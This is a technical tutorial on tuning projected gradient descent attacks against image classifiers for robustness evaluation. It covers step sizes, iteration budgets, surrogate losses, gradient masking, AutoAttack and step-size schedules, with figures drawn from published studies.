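# Step sizes, iteration budgets and Auto-PGD in gradient attacks on image classifiers

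## What a PGD attack computes and why its settings change the result

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each of a fixed set of classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a change too slight for a person to notice can make most such classifiers predict the wrong class. They call the altered picture an adversarial example, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for one. PGD needs full access to the model because it uses the gradient of a loss function, which measures the model's error. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter.

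Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attack the form that most evaluations still use. People report its result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Robust accuracy depends on both the model and how well the attacker set up the search. Mądry and colleagues attacked one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the same limit on changes to the images, they measured a robust accuracy of 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20.

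### The problem and the update

Let x be the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and y its correct class. The attacker may choose any image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than the radius ε. This set is the L-infinity ball around x. The attacker would like to maximize a function that equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, but that function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives no direction. PGD therefore maximizes a smoother stand-in, the surrogate loss L:

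maximize L(x′, y) subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

It does so by repeating one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing L is the same as descending −L.)

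*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives why the step uses only the sign of the gradient. Near the current point the loss is roughly linear, so a small move δ raises it by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ over the pixels, where g is the gradient. If each δᵢ can be anything between −η and +η, the sum is largest when each δᵢ is η times the sign of gᵢ. If the attack instead limits the Euclidean (L2) length of the whole change, the same argument gives a step of η · g/‖g‖₂, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer.

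The sign step also makes the step size easier to choose, as Mądry and colleagues found, because it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly η, regardless of the gradient's size. An attacker can set η as a fraction of ε and reuse that fraction on other models with some hope that it will have the same effect.

For the L-infinity ball, the projection consists of two clips. The PGD routine in Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, first limits each pixel's change to ±ε and then limits the pixel to the range 0 to 1. Both constraints restrict each pixel separately to an interval, so the result is the exact nearest allowed point. But for the L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, Croce and Hein show that projecting onto the ball and then clipping prevents the attack from reaching part of the allowed region.

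### Two iterations by hand

This example uses an image of three pixels, with ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255. Values in the table are in units of 1/255, so 0 is black and 255 is white. The starting point is random within the ball, rounded here to whole levels, and the gradient signs are invented.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 254 | 60 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 246 to 255 | 52 to 68 |
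| Random start | 127 | 253 | 57 |
| Gradient sign, iteration 1 | + | + | − |
| After the step | 129 | 255 | 55 |
| After projection and clipping | 128 | 255 | 55 |
| Gradient sign, iteration 2 | + | + | + |
| After the step | 130 | 257 | 57 |
| After projection and clipping | 128 | 255 | 57 |

Pixel 1 reaches the edge of the ball in the first iteration and stays there. Pixel 2 stops at white, one level above its original value, although the radius would allow eight. Pixel 3 goes down two levels, then back up two. If the loss peaked with pixel 3 at 56, a fixed step of two levels would keep skipping the peak.

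### The settings and the losses

Four quantities describe a run:

- The radius ε is the largest allowed change to a pixel. It belongs to the question and is no tuning knob, since a different ε measures a different kind of robustness. The usual values are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection.
- The step size η is how far one iteration moves a pixel before projection.
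- The iteration budget N is the number of gradient steps in one run. The product N·η is the reach, the farthest a pixel can travel.
- A restart is a further run from another random starting point, keeping any success found in any run.

Torchattacks defaults to the values of the worked example with N = 10. The reach is then 20/255, slightly more than the 16/255 width of a pixel's allowed range. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that PGD takes, computes its robustness figures with N = 20, η = 0.25ε and three restarts.

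Three surrogate losses are common. In their definitions, zᵢ is the model's raw score (its logit) for class i, and p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

- Cross-entropy is −log p_y, the loss most classifiers train on.
- The margin loss, or CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score.
- The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant leaves it unchanged. It comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

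### Why the error runs in one direction

The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute it for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, that the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack instead tests only the changes that its search visits.

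The two possible outcomes for an image then carry very different weight. An adversarial example is a proof: anyone can feed it to the model, see the wrong prediction, and check that it lies within ε. A failed search proves nothing, as an adversarial example may sit somewhere the search never went. So the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. A step that is too large, a budget that is too small or a badly chosen loss can all leave the bound too high, and the model then looks safer than it is. Only a bug that lets the image leave the allowed region can push the figure below the truth. (Certification methods bound robust accuracy from below, often far below.)

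Mądry and colleagues report a set of figures that shows the bound tightening. They attacked a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3:

| Steps | Starting points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

All four numbers are valid bounds for the same network. The last is the most informative, though the table does not rule out a lower one.

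Restarts tighten the bound only if the evaluator combines them image by image. Suppose two runs each fool the model on 50 of 100 images. Averaging the runs gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but if the two sets of images do not overlap, the true figure is zero because every image has an adversarial example from one of the runs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend counting an image as robust only if the model withstands every restart of every attack on it.

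When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values. It is therefore a little surprising that restarting from 20 points lowered accuracy under the 40-step MNIST attack by 2.8 points. Presumably some images sit so close to the boundary between classes that small differences in loss determine whether they are misclassified.

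Adding restarts to a PGD attack, or running it for more iterations from the same start with the same step size η, cannot raise the measured robust accuracy, provided the attack keeps every successful adversarial example it finds. Either increasing or decreasing η can raise it, so the step size is harder to get right.

### Raising the loss and crossing the boundary

PGD maximizes a loss, while robust accuracy depends only on whether the model's predictions are correct. When the loss is cross-entropy, the image with the highest loss may be classified correctly even though another image within the attack's reach is misclassified. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, shown here with numbers added for illustration. Suppose there are ten classes and the attack can choose between two images. On image A, the model spreads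 its probability almost evenly: 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for one wrong class and 0.10 for each of the rest. On image B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The model classifies A correctly and B wrongly, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 on A and 0.71 on B. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy perfectly would therefore choose A and report a failure.

A loss value shows whether an image is classified correctly only when it is low or high enough. Below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. Above the logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.30 for ten classes, some wrong class has a higher probability than the correct one. Between these two values the prediction could be right or wrong, and this range widens as the number of classes grows.

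The margin loss has no such band, because it is positive exactly when a wrong class is ahead. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin within the ball is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists. Their theorem is about the global maximum, but PGD finds local maxima, so the margin loss can still do worse on some models. On the MNIST network above, 40 steps on the margin loss left 94.0% robust accuracy, a slightly weaker attack than cross-entropy, which left 93.2%. The margin loss did better on average when Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models. Their most often successful fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR.

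Average loss over many images can also be misleading. Raising the loss on an image the model already misclassifies doesn't increase the number of misclassified images. The average can therefore keep rising while the attack makes no progress on the images the model still classifies correctly.

### The best iterate and the last one

The loss does not have to rise at every step, so a run can reach an adversarial example and then move to a point that the model classifies correctly. An attack that checks only its final point will then record the image as robust. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used Python libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. When they repeated the original evaluations of two published defences, this event, which they call a silent success, occurred on 23% of the samples for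 one and 33% for the other.

Both of those defences have a jagged loss surface, one by design and the other because it randomly transforms each input. On an ordinary adversarially trained network (one whose training included attacked images), Pintor and colleagues detected no silent successes with 100 steps. The flaw may therefore not matter on such a model, but an evaluator seldom knows beforehand which kind of model they are testing.

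Fixing this takes little extra computation. Each iteration already runs the model on the current image to get the gradient, which also gives the prediction, so only the final point needs an extra run. The attack can stop at the first wrong prediction, or record the misclassified point and continue. Recording only the point with the highest loss is not quite enough, as images A and B illustrate. The Torchattacks code for Auto-PGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, therefore records both the highest-loss point and the most recent misclassified point. It counts the attack on an image as successful if the model misclassified any iterate, and runs further restarts only on images where the attack has not yet succeeded.

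### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

PGD fails on some models at any setting of η and N. In gradient masking, a model's gradients vanish or are misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Rounding can cause this. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and on a very confident model the computer rounds it to exactly zero. The sign step works with tiny gradients, but it does not move a pixel whose gradient is zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, made the same attack far more effective.

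AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, guards against such surprises by combining different kinds of search in a fixed sequence of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the classifier mislabel. The first two are Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that targets one wrong class at a time. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches and uses no gradients.

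In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each part contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three models without gradient masking, FAB and Square Attack together raised the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points but more than quadrupled the number of model evaluations per image. On a fourth model, whose defence relies on masking, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. A search that ignores gradients should not beat one that uses them, and Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as strong evidence of masking.

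## Choosing a fixed step size

A fixed step size η must be large enough for the steps together to move any pixel as far as the radius ε allows, but small enough for the run to settle close to a maximum of the loss. An evaluator can calculate the total possible movement before starting the attack. How small the steps must be depends on the model, so an evaluator usually has to try several sizes.

### Reaching the edge of the ball

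If the run starts from the original image, the edge of the allowed range is ε away, so the reach N·η must be at least ε. If it starts from a random point, a pixel may start at one edge while the loss is highest at the other, so the reach must be at least 2ε.

The Torchattacks defaults (ε = 8/255, η = 2/255 and N = 10) meet both conditions. The reach is 2.5ε, and a pixel can cross from one edge to the other in eight iterations. If the evaluator lowers η to 0.5/255 and leaves N at 10, the attack still runs without an error message, but the reach falls to 5/255, or 0.625ε. A run from the original image then tests a radius of 5/255, whatever ε the evaluator reports. A random start helps a little because some pixels begin closer to a given edge. The distance to that edge is uniformly distributed between 0 and 16/255, so about 31% of pixels (5 in 16) can reach it.

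*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted the attack to changes within a lower-dimensional subspace. With some standard step sizes, the change never reached size ε, so the effective radius was significantly smaller than the stated one.

Meeting the reach condition exactly leaves no room for the gradient to change sign during the attack. With a reach of exactly ε, a single reversal leaves a pixel that started at its original value short of the edge. If the gradient pushes a pixel towards a given edge in a share p of the iterations and away from it in the rest, the pixel's net movement is (2p − 1)·N·η, provided it does not hit an edge on the way. With a reach of 2.5ε, crossing the whole ball therefore requires p = 0.9, and covering a distance of ε requires p = 0.7.

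The 2023 study allows for this by treating the iterates as a random walk. In an L2 attack, N steps of length η in unrelated directions typically end about η√N from the start. To cover a distance of ε, η therefore has to be about ε/√N, which is ε/10 for 100 steps and roughly ε/3 for 10. Successive gradients usually agree more than random directions do, so this is a cautious estimate of how far the attack travels.

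### Settling near a maximum

When the loss peaks at a value inside a pixel's allowed range, a fixed step can keep jumping over that value, as with pixel 3 in the worked example. The pixel then alternates between two values on either side of the peak, and the nearer one can be up to η/2 away, which is one brightness level when η = 2/255 and four when η = 8/255. In the paper that introduced Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein point out that a fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems.

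For many pixels, the gradient keeps the same sign throughout the run. Such a pixel moves to the edge of the ball and the projection holds it there, whether η is small or large. The step size affects the final image mainly through the pixels whose gradient sign changes as the rest of the image changes. If the model's loss is close to linear across the ball, there are few such pixels, so a wide range of step sizes leads to nearly the same image. This is presumably why the choice of η matters so little when attacking many adversarially trained models.

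### Rules of thumb and common settings

One popular rule sets η = 2.5ε/N. The N steps can then move a total of 2.5ε, enough to cross the ball from any starting point with some movement left over. For ten steps, the rule gives η = ε/4. People often credit it to Mądry and colleagues, but their main experiments instead used a step size of 0.01 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and kept it the same when the number of steps changed.

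*Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses a step size of 0.25ε, which it describes as consistent with common evaluation protocols. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the Python attack library SecML-Torch, sets the same fraction by hand. The table compares the reach of these settings.

| Setting | ε | η | N | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 3.33ε |
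| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| Torchattacks default | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5ε |
| SecML-Torch tutorial | 4/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.25ε | 20 | 5ε |

The seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 can move a pixel slightly less than 2ε in total. From a random start, about one pixel in eight begins too far from a given edge of its allowed range to reach it. Going from 7 to 20 steps therefore let the attack move pixels farther and refine the image more, and either may explain part of the drop in robust accuracy. The 40-step MNIST attack has a shorter reach of 1.33ε, but this is enough for most MNIST pixels. They are pure black or pure white, so they can change in only one direction and their allowed range is ε wide.

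A default step size is safe only with the default radius. In Torchattacks, for example, the default η does not scale with ε, so raising ε to 0.3 for MNIST and changing nothing else gives a reach of 20/255, or about 0.08, roughly a quarter of the radius. Setting η as a fraction of ε in the evaluation script avoids this.

### What step-size sweeps found

In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced FAB and tuned PGD as a baseline for it. They tried step sizes of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 on several models and radii, with 150 iterations per run. Even the smallest step size allows a total movement of 2ε, so the sweep mostly tests how well PGD converges at each step size. On average, ε/10 worked best for L-infinity attacks, ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1.

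The 2.5ε/N rule would have given a step of ε/60 for these runs, a sixth of the best L-infinity step. It equals ε/4 at 10 iterations and ε/10 at 25, but at 100 or more its steps are well below the ones that did best. Smaller steps do not compensate by converging more precisely. In the Auto-PGD paper, Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with fixed steps from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, and the runs with those steps did not end with better results.

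The same paper contains the broadest comparison. Croce and Hein ran plain PGD on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of eight of the CIFAR-10 models under cross-entropy attacks. It identifies each model by its source paper's first author, or by both authors if there are two. The radius is 0.02 for Pang and 8/255 for the others.

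| Model | η = ε/10 | η = ε/4 | η = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.01 | 61.86 | 63.15 |
| Mądry | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 |
| Shafahi | 44.45 | 45.60 | 48.83 |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38 | 66.79 | 57.31 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69 | 71.42 | 62.52 |
| Mustafa | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 |
| Pang (2019) | 7.27 | 5.96 | 17.23 |
| Chan | 1.89 | 1.89 | 9.67 |

The results for Carmon and Mądry are typical of adversarially trained models. Carmon's accuracy under attack differed by 0.15 points, or 15 images out of 10,000, between steps of ε/10 and ε/4, while a step of 2ε weakened the attack by one or two points. The margin loss and DLR gave nearly the same pattern on Carmon's model. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that other settings for their 20-step attack on CIFAR-10 did not lower accuracy significantly.

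Shafahi's model is an exception. It is also adversarially trained, but its measured accuracy rose by more than a point when the step size increased from ε/10 to ε/4, and by another three points at 2ε. Since ε/10 was the smallest step size tested, an even smaller one might have lowered measured accuracy further.

Neither of the two smaller steps is clearly better overall. With cross-entropy, ε/4 gave the stronger attack on 26 of the 31 CIFAR-10 models, usually by a fraction of a point, while ε/10 was stronger on five of the nine MNIST models.

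AutoAttack later lowered the published robust accuracy of the last five defences in the table by 15 to 33 points. The step size matters far more for these models, and no single choice is reliable for all of them. Raising η from ε/10 to 2ε cut the measured accuracy of Mustafa's model by almost 13 points. On Pang's 2019 model, measured accuracy was 11 points higher with 2ε than with ε/4. An evaluator who tuned η on one of these two models and reused it on the other would have badly overestimated the second model's robustness.

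The loss can determine whether the step size matters. On the CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradients round to zero, PGD with cross-entropy left 78.94% robust accuracy at all three step sizes. With DLR, it left 57.45% at ε/10, 51.99% at ε/4 and 44.62% at 2ε. The FAB paper reports a similar case, for a network that Pang and colleagues published in 2020. Croce and Hein measured 90.2% robust accuracy with both ε/10 and ε/2. After they divided the network's scores by a million to restore the gradients, PGD left 12.9% with ε/10 and 2.5% with ε/2. It therefore makes sense to fix the loss before tuning η, since the step size will wrongly appear to make no difference if the gradients have vanished.

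An evaluator can run the attack with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε and combine the results image by image, as with restarts. This takes three times as much compute as a single setting. It will probably gain little on an ordinary adversarially trained model, but a large gap between the three results is useful evidence that something is wrong with the gradients.

### Why very large steps sometimes work

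A step of 2ε is as wide as the whole ball. Wherever a pixel currently sits in its allowed range, the step takes it to the edge or beyond, and the projection puts it exactly on the edge. If no gradient entry is zero, the update therefore reduces to

xₜ₊₁ = x + ε · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))

followed by clipping to the range 0 to 1. The current image xₜ affects the next one only through its gradient signs. Every image after the start lies at a corner of the ball, where each pixel has its lowest or highest allowed value.

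If the loss were exactly linear, the first step would reach the best corner and the run would stay there. When the loss is curved, the gradient at the new corner has different signs for many pixels, and those pixels jump to the opposite end of their allowed range. The run then visits a series of corners that may be far apart. With 100 iterations and five restarts, it tests up to 500 corners and succeeds if the model misclassifies any of them.

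Croce and Hein call this an "informed random search" in the Auto-PGD paper. It is informed because the gradient picks each corner, and it resembles random search because the jumps are far too long to follow a slope. They suggest that it helps on certain defences because those defences alter the loss surface in a way that defeats ordinary gradient-based optimization. On such a surface, a run with small steps can follow misleading local slopes and stay near its starting point, whereas long jumps sample distant parts of the ball.

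The same behaviour weakens the attack on a smoother loss surface. Some adversarial examples need certain pixels at intermediate values, which a search over corners never reaches. Others need small corrections to many pixels, and a 2ε step overshoots them. This may explain the results on the Pang and Chan models, where the smaller steps had already brought accuracy close to zero.

Even when 2ε is the best of the three step sizes, another attack can reduce robust accuracy much further. Step size made the largest difference in the comparison on a model by Wang and Zhang, whose robust accuracy under DLR attacks was 61.40% at ε/10 and 38.23% at 2ε. AutoAttack reduced it to 29.35%.

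### When PGD was weaker than a single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step from the original input, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient sign. PGD is normally the stronger attack. On their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, about ten points higher than under 20-step PGD.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, found the reverse. They attacked small neural networks that classify web addresses as phishing or legitimate, or network traffic as normal or malicious. The inputs were tables of numerical features, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They tested radii from 0 to 0.3 and ran PGD with ten steps of 0.01. At ε = 0.3, accuracy on the phishing data fell from about 91% to 30% under FGSM, but only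 to about 72% under PGD. They attributed this to the projection, which in their view made PGD's changes smaller.

In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, followed up by varying the step size while keeping N at 10. They reported the average accuracy over all radii from 0 to 0.3, so a lower number means a stronger attack. These are the results on the network-traffic data, with the reach of each setting added:

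| Attack | η | Reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | one step of ε | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD overtook FGSM somewhere between η = 0.02 and η = 0.05. This closely matches the prediction from reach, since ten steps need η = 0.03 to cover the largest radius. At η = 0.05 the reach already exceeded every radius in the test, and doubling η to 0.10 improved the attack by only 0.005. The curves in the earlier paper also fit this prediction. With a reach of 0.10, a run that starts at the original input is the same attack at every radius above 0.10, so accuracy should stop falling there. Rajhans and Khawarey observed that accuracy under PGD stayed comparatively stable as ε grew.

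In the follow-up paper, Rajhans and Khawarey still blame the projection, but their argument is flawed. For small radii such as 0.033, they reason that ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the ball and that clipping then keeps the input from ever reaching the boundary. But clipping an overshoot leaves the feature exactly on the boundary, which is where FGSM puts it. For ε = 0.3, they treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to ε, although the sum is 0.10. If projection were weakening the attack, larger steps should have weakened it further, since the projection cuts off more of each one, but in the measurements larger steps made the attack stronger.

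In this experiment, both FGSM and PGD used the exact gradients of the network under attack, so a mismatch between models is not the cause either. Such a mismatch can matter when attackers lack access to a model's gradients and compute them on a substitute (surrogate) model, because an iterative attack can then adapt too closely to the substitute.

Rajhans and Khawarey recommend η = ε/N for future work. This would have fixed most of the problem, but the steps add up to exactly ε, so any feature whose gradient changes sign along the way ends up short of the boundary. A step size of 2.5ε/N is safer for a ten-step run. Rajhans and Khawarey also treat the problem as specific to tables of rescaled features, but the arithmetic is the same for images, and ten steps of 0.01 would fall just as far short on MNIST at ε = 0.3.

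## Lowering the step size during the attack

A fixed step size is a compromise between large steps, which can cross the ball, and small steps, which can settle near a maximum. Starting with large steps and ending with small ones avoids this compromise. An attack only needs such a schedule if its steps do not already shrink near the maximum.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an attack maximizes the loss −(x − 0.3)² over a single variable x between −1 and 1. Plain gradient ascent adds η times the gradient, which here is −2(x − 0.3). Each update multiplies the distance to the maximum by 1 − 2η, so the distance halves at every iteration when η = 0.25. These steps shrink because the gradient does, whereas a sign step moves x by η however flat the loss has become.

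The table starts all three runs at 0 with η = 0.25. The third column halves η whenever the gradient changes sign.

| Iteration | Sign step, fixed η | Sign step, halved at each reversal | Raw gradient, fixed η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.295 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.297 | 0.298 |

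With a fixed step size, the sign update alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 forever. Halving η once would only narrow the alternation to 0.25 and 0.375, and the better point would still be 0.25. The run approaches 0.3 only if the halving continues.

Keeping the best iterate without lowering the step size works poorly with many pixels, even though 0.25 is close to the best value for a single pixel. Suppose 1,000 pixels each have this loss, and at any moment half of them are at 0.25 and half at 0.5. Every iterate then falls 21.25 short of the maximum total loss. Setting every pixel to 0.25 would reduce the shortfall to 2.5, but no iterate has all its pixels there.

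If the peak is instead at 1.7, outside the allowed range, fixed sign steps move x to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and then 1, the best allowed point, where the projection keeps it. Decaying the step size doesn't help here and can make the result worse. If η halves at every iteration, the steps add up to less than 0.5, so x never gets halfway to the edge.

### Conditions for convergence

A loss is concave if it curves downward everywhere, so any local maximum is also the global one. If its gradient also changes by at most L times the distance moved, raw-gradient ascent converges for any constant step below 2/L. In the example, L is 2, so the limit is 1. At exactly η = 1, a run starting from 0 alternates between 0 and 0.6 indefinitely. The result also holds with projection. Boyd explains in the lecture slides *Subgradient Methods for Constrained Problems* that projecting onto a convex set never increases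 the distance to the optimum.

Sign steps of a fixed size lack this guarantee even on simple problems. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of minimizing x₁² + x₂² from (η/2, η/2) with step size η, where the iterate alternates forever between that point and (−η/2, −η/2). The paper fixes this by multiplying the sign step by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so that steps shrink as the gradient does. It proves that the error then shrinks geometrically on strongly convex problems, again for constant multipliers below 2/L, but with L now defined by measuring a change in x by its largest coordinate.

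Attackers have practical reasons to avoid steps that depend on the gradient's size. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, point out that gradients near the original image are often small, so a raw-gradient attack needs a large η to make progress. The large η then moves the iterate out of the ball, and the projection leaves it nearly stuck. On a model with gradient masking, raw-gradient steps could shrink to almost nothing.

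For sign steps in the L-infinity ball, a short calculation gives the remaining error. Let dᵢ be the distance from pixel i to the edge its gradient points towards, and let

G = Σ |gᵢ| · dᵢ

G, the Frank-Wolfe gap, is the most the loss could rise within the ball if the loss were linear. Chen and colleagues use it to measure convergence. It is zero exactly when the current point is stationary, meaning that no allowed direction raises the loss to first order.

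One sign step followed by clipping moves pixel i by η or by dᵢ, whichever is smaller. Because dᵢ is at most 2ε, that is at least dᵢ · η/(2ε), provided η is no larger than 2ε. With L measured as in Li and colleagues' result, the loss therefore rises by at least

η·G/(2ε) − L·η²/2

This is positive as long as G exceeds ε·L·η. With a constant η, G must fall to about ε·L·η at some point, but nothing guarantees further progress. If the loss is concave, it is at most G below its maximum, so the error bound is proportional to η.

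This error is removed if the step sizes tend to zero and their sum grows without limit. Lecture notes from Stanford University give the same conditions for steps normalized to a chosen Euclidean length, the kind L2 attacks use. The infinite sum ensures that the steps can cover any distance, which matters when the width of the search region is unknown. In a ball of known radius ε, the steps must add up to at least 2ε to reach every point from any start, and a schedule can meet both conditions but still fall short of that total in a finite number of iterations. For example, steps of 0.25ε/t at iteration t tend to zero and have an infinite sum, but the first 100 add up to only 1.3ε.

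### How much of this applies to networks

PGD with the raw gradient converges on smooth convex problems if its constant step is small enough. Croce and Hein write the update this way, but say that a fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. Their claim is too broad for the raw-gradient update, but correct for sign steps, normalized steps, and any loss with kinks.

Kinks matter because many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. The class scores are linear in the pixels between the points where units switch on or off. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, note that for a linear classifier both cross-entropy and the margin loss are convex in the input, meaning that they curve upward. A convex function has no isolated peak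 inside an interval. In a ReLU network, an isolated peak along any one pixel must therefore lie at a kink or at the edge of the pixel's range.

The gradient need not fade on the way to a kink. The loss −|x − 0.3| has a slope of +1 or −1 everywhere except at its peak, so raw-gradient ascent with η = 0.25 alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 just as the sign step did. Davenport (2020) gives the general bound for raw-gradient steps on convex problems with kinks. If R is the initial distance to the optimum and M the largest gradient length, the best error after N steps is at most

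R²/(2Nη) + M²η/2

More iterations shrink the first term only. For ReLU networks Croce and Hein's remark is therefore a fair warning even about raw-gradient steps.

Lowering the step size may not make sign steps converge if the function has kinks. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, construct the function c·|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with c between 0 and 1 and its minimum at (0, 0). Wherever x₁ and x₂ differ and their sum is not zero, the second term outweighs the first, so the two gradient entries have opposite signs. A sign step then raises one variable and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, so such a run cannot reach the minimum with any choice of step sizes.

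Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, attribute instability in sign-based attacks to a constant step size η. They rewrite the sign step as the gradient multiplied, at each pixel i, by η/|gᵢ|, which grows without limit as the gradient gᵢ approaches zero. Their modified attack never lets a pixel's factor grow and also reduces the overall step as 1/√t. They prove that the error of the averaged iterates falls as 1/√N, assuming that the loss is concave across the perturbation ball. They say this assumption is mild because a successful attack raises the loss and the ball is small. But a loss can rise between two points whether or not it is concave, and for a linear classifier it is convex.

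Their main evidence of instability also comes from a different setting, in which they computed attacks on one ImageNet model and tested them on another. The success rate fell from 37.1% after 2 iterations to 15.5% after 20. An attack that fits the first model too closely would produce the same decline, even if it had converged on that model.

The loss of a real network is generally not concave, so theory can guarantee a stationary point at most. The inequality for sign steps doesn't require concavity, so with decaying steps G still comes arbitrarily close to zero on a smooth loss. Decay helps a run settle but doesn't ensure that it settles on a good peak, and cutting the step size early may commit the attack to a poor one.

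### Schedules fixed in advance

Most schedules in use start from a step size η₀ and lower it by a simple rule. With iterations numbered from t = 0 to N − 1, linear decay uses η₀(1 − t/N) and cosine decay uses (η₀/2)(1 + cos(πt/N)). Cosine decay keeps the step large for longer at the start and small for longer at the end. Both schedules have a reach of η₀(N + 1)/2, about half that of a fixed step size η₀.

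Piecewise schedules cut the step abruptly instead. Gowal and colleagues usually begin tuning with a schedule that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at iterations N/2 and 3N/4. They combine this schedule with the margin loss and Adam, an optimizer that rescales each pixel's step using its past gradients. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced GAMA-PGD, which takes sign steps of 2ε and cuts them tenfold at iterations 60 and 85 of 100. On MNIST, it starts with steps of ε and cuts them at iterations 50 and 75.

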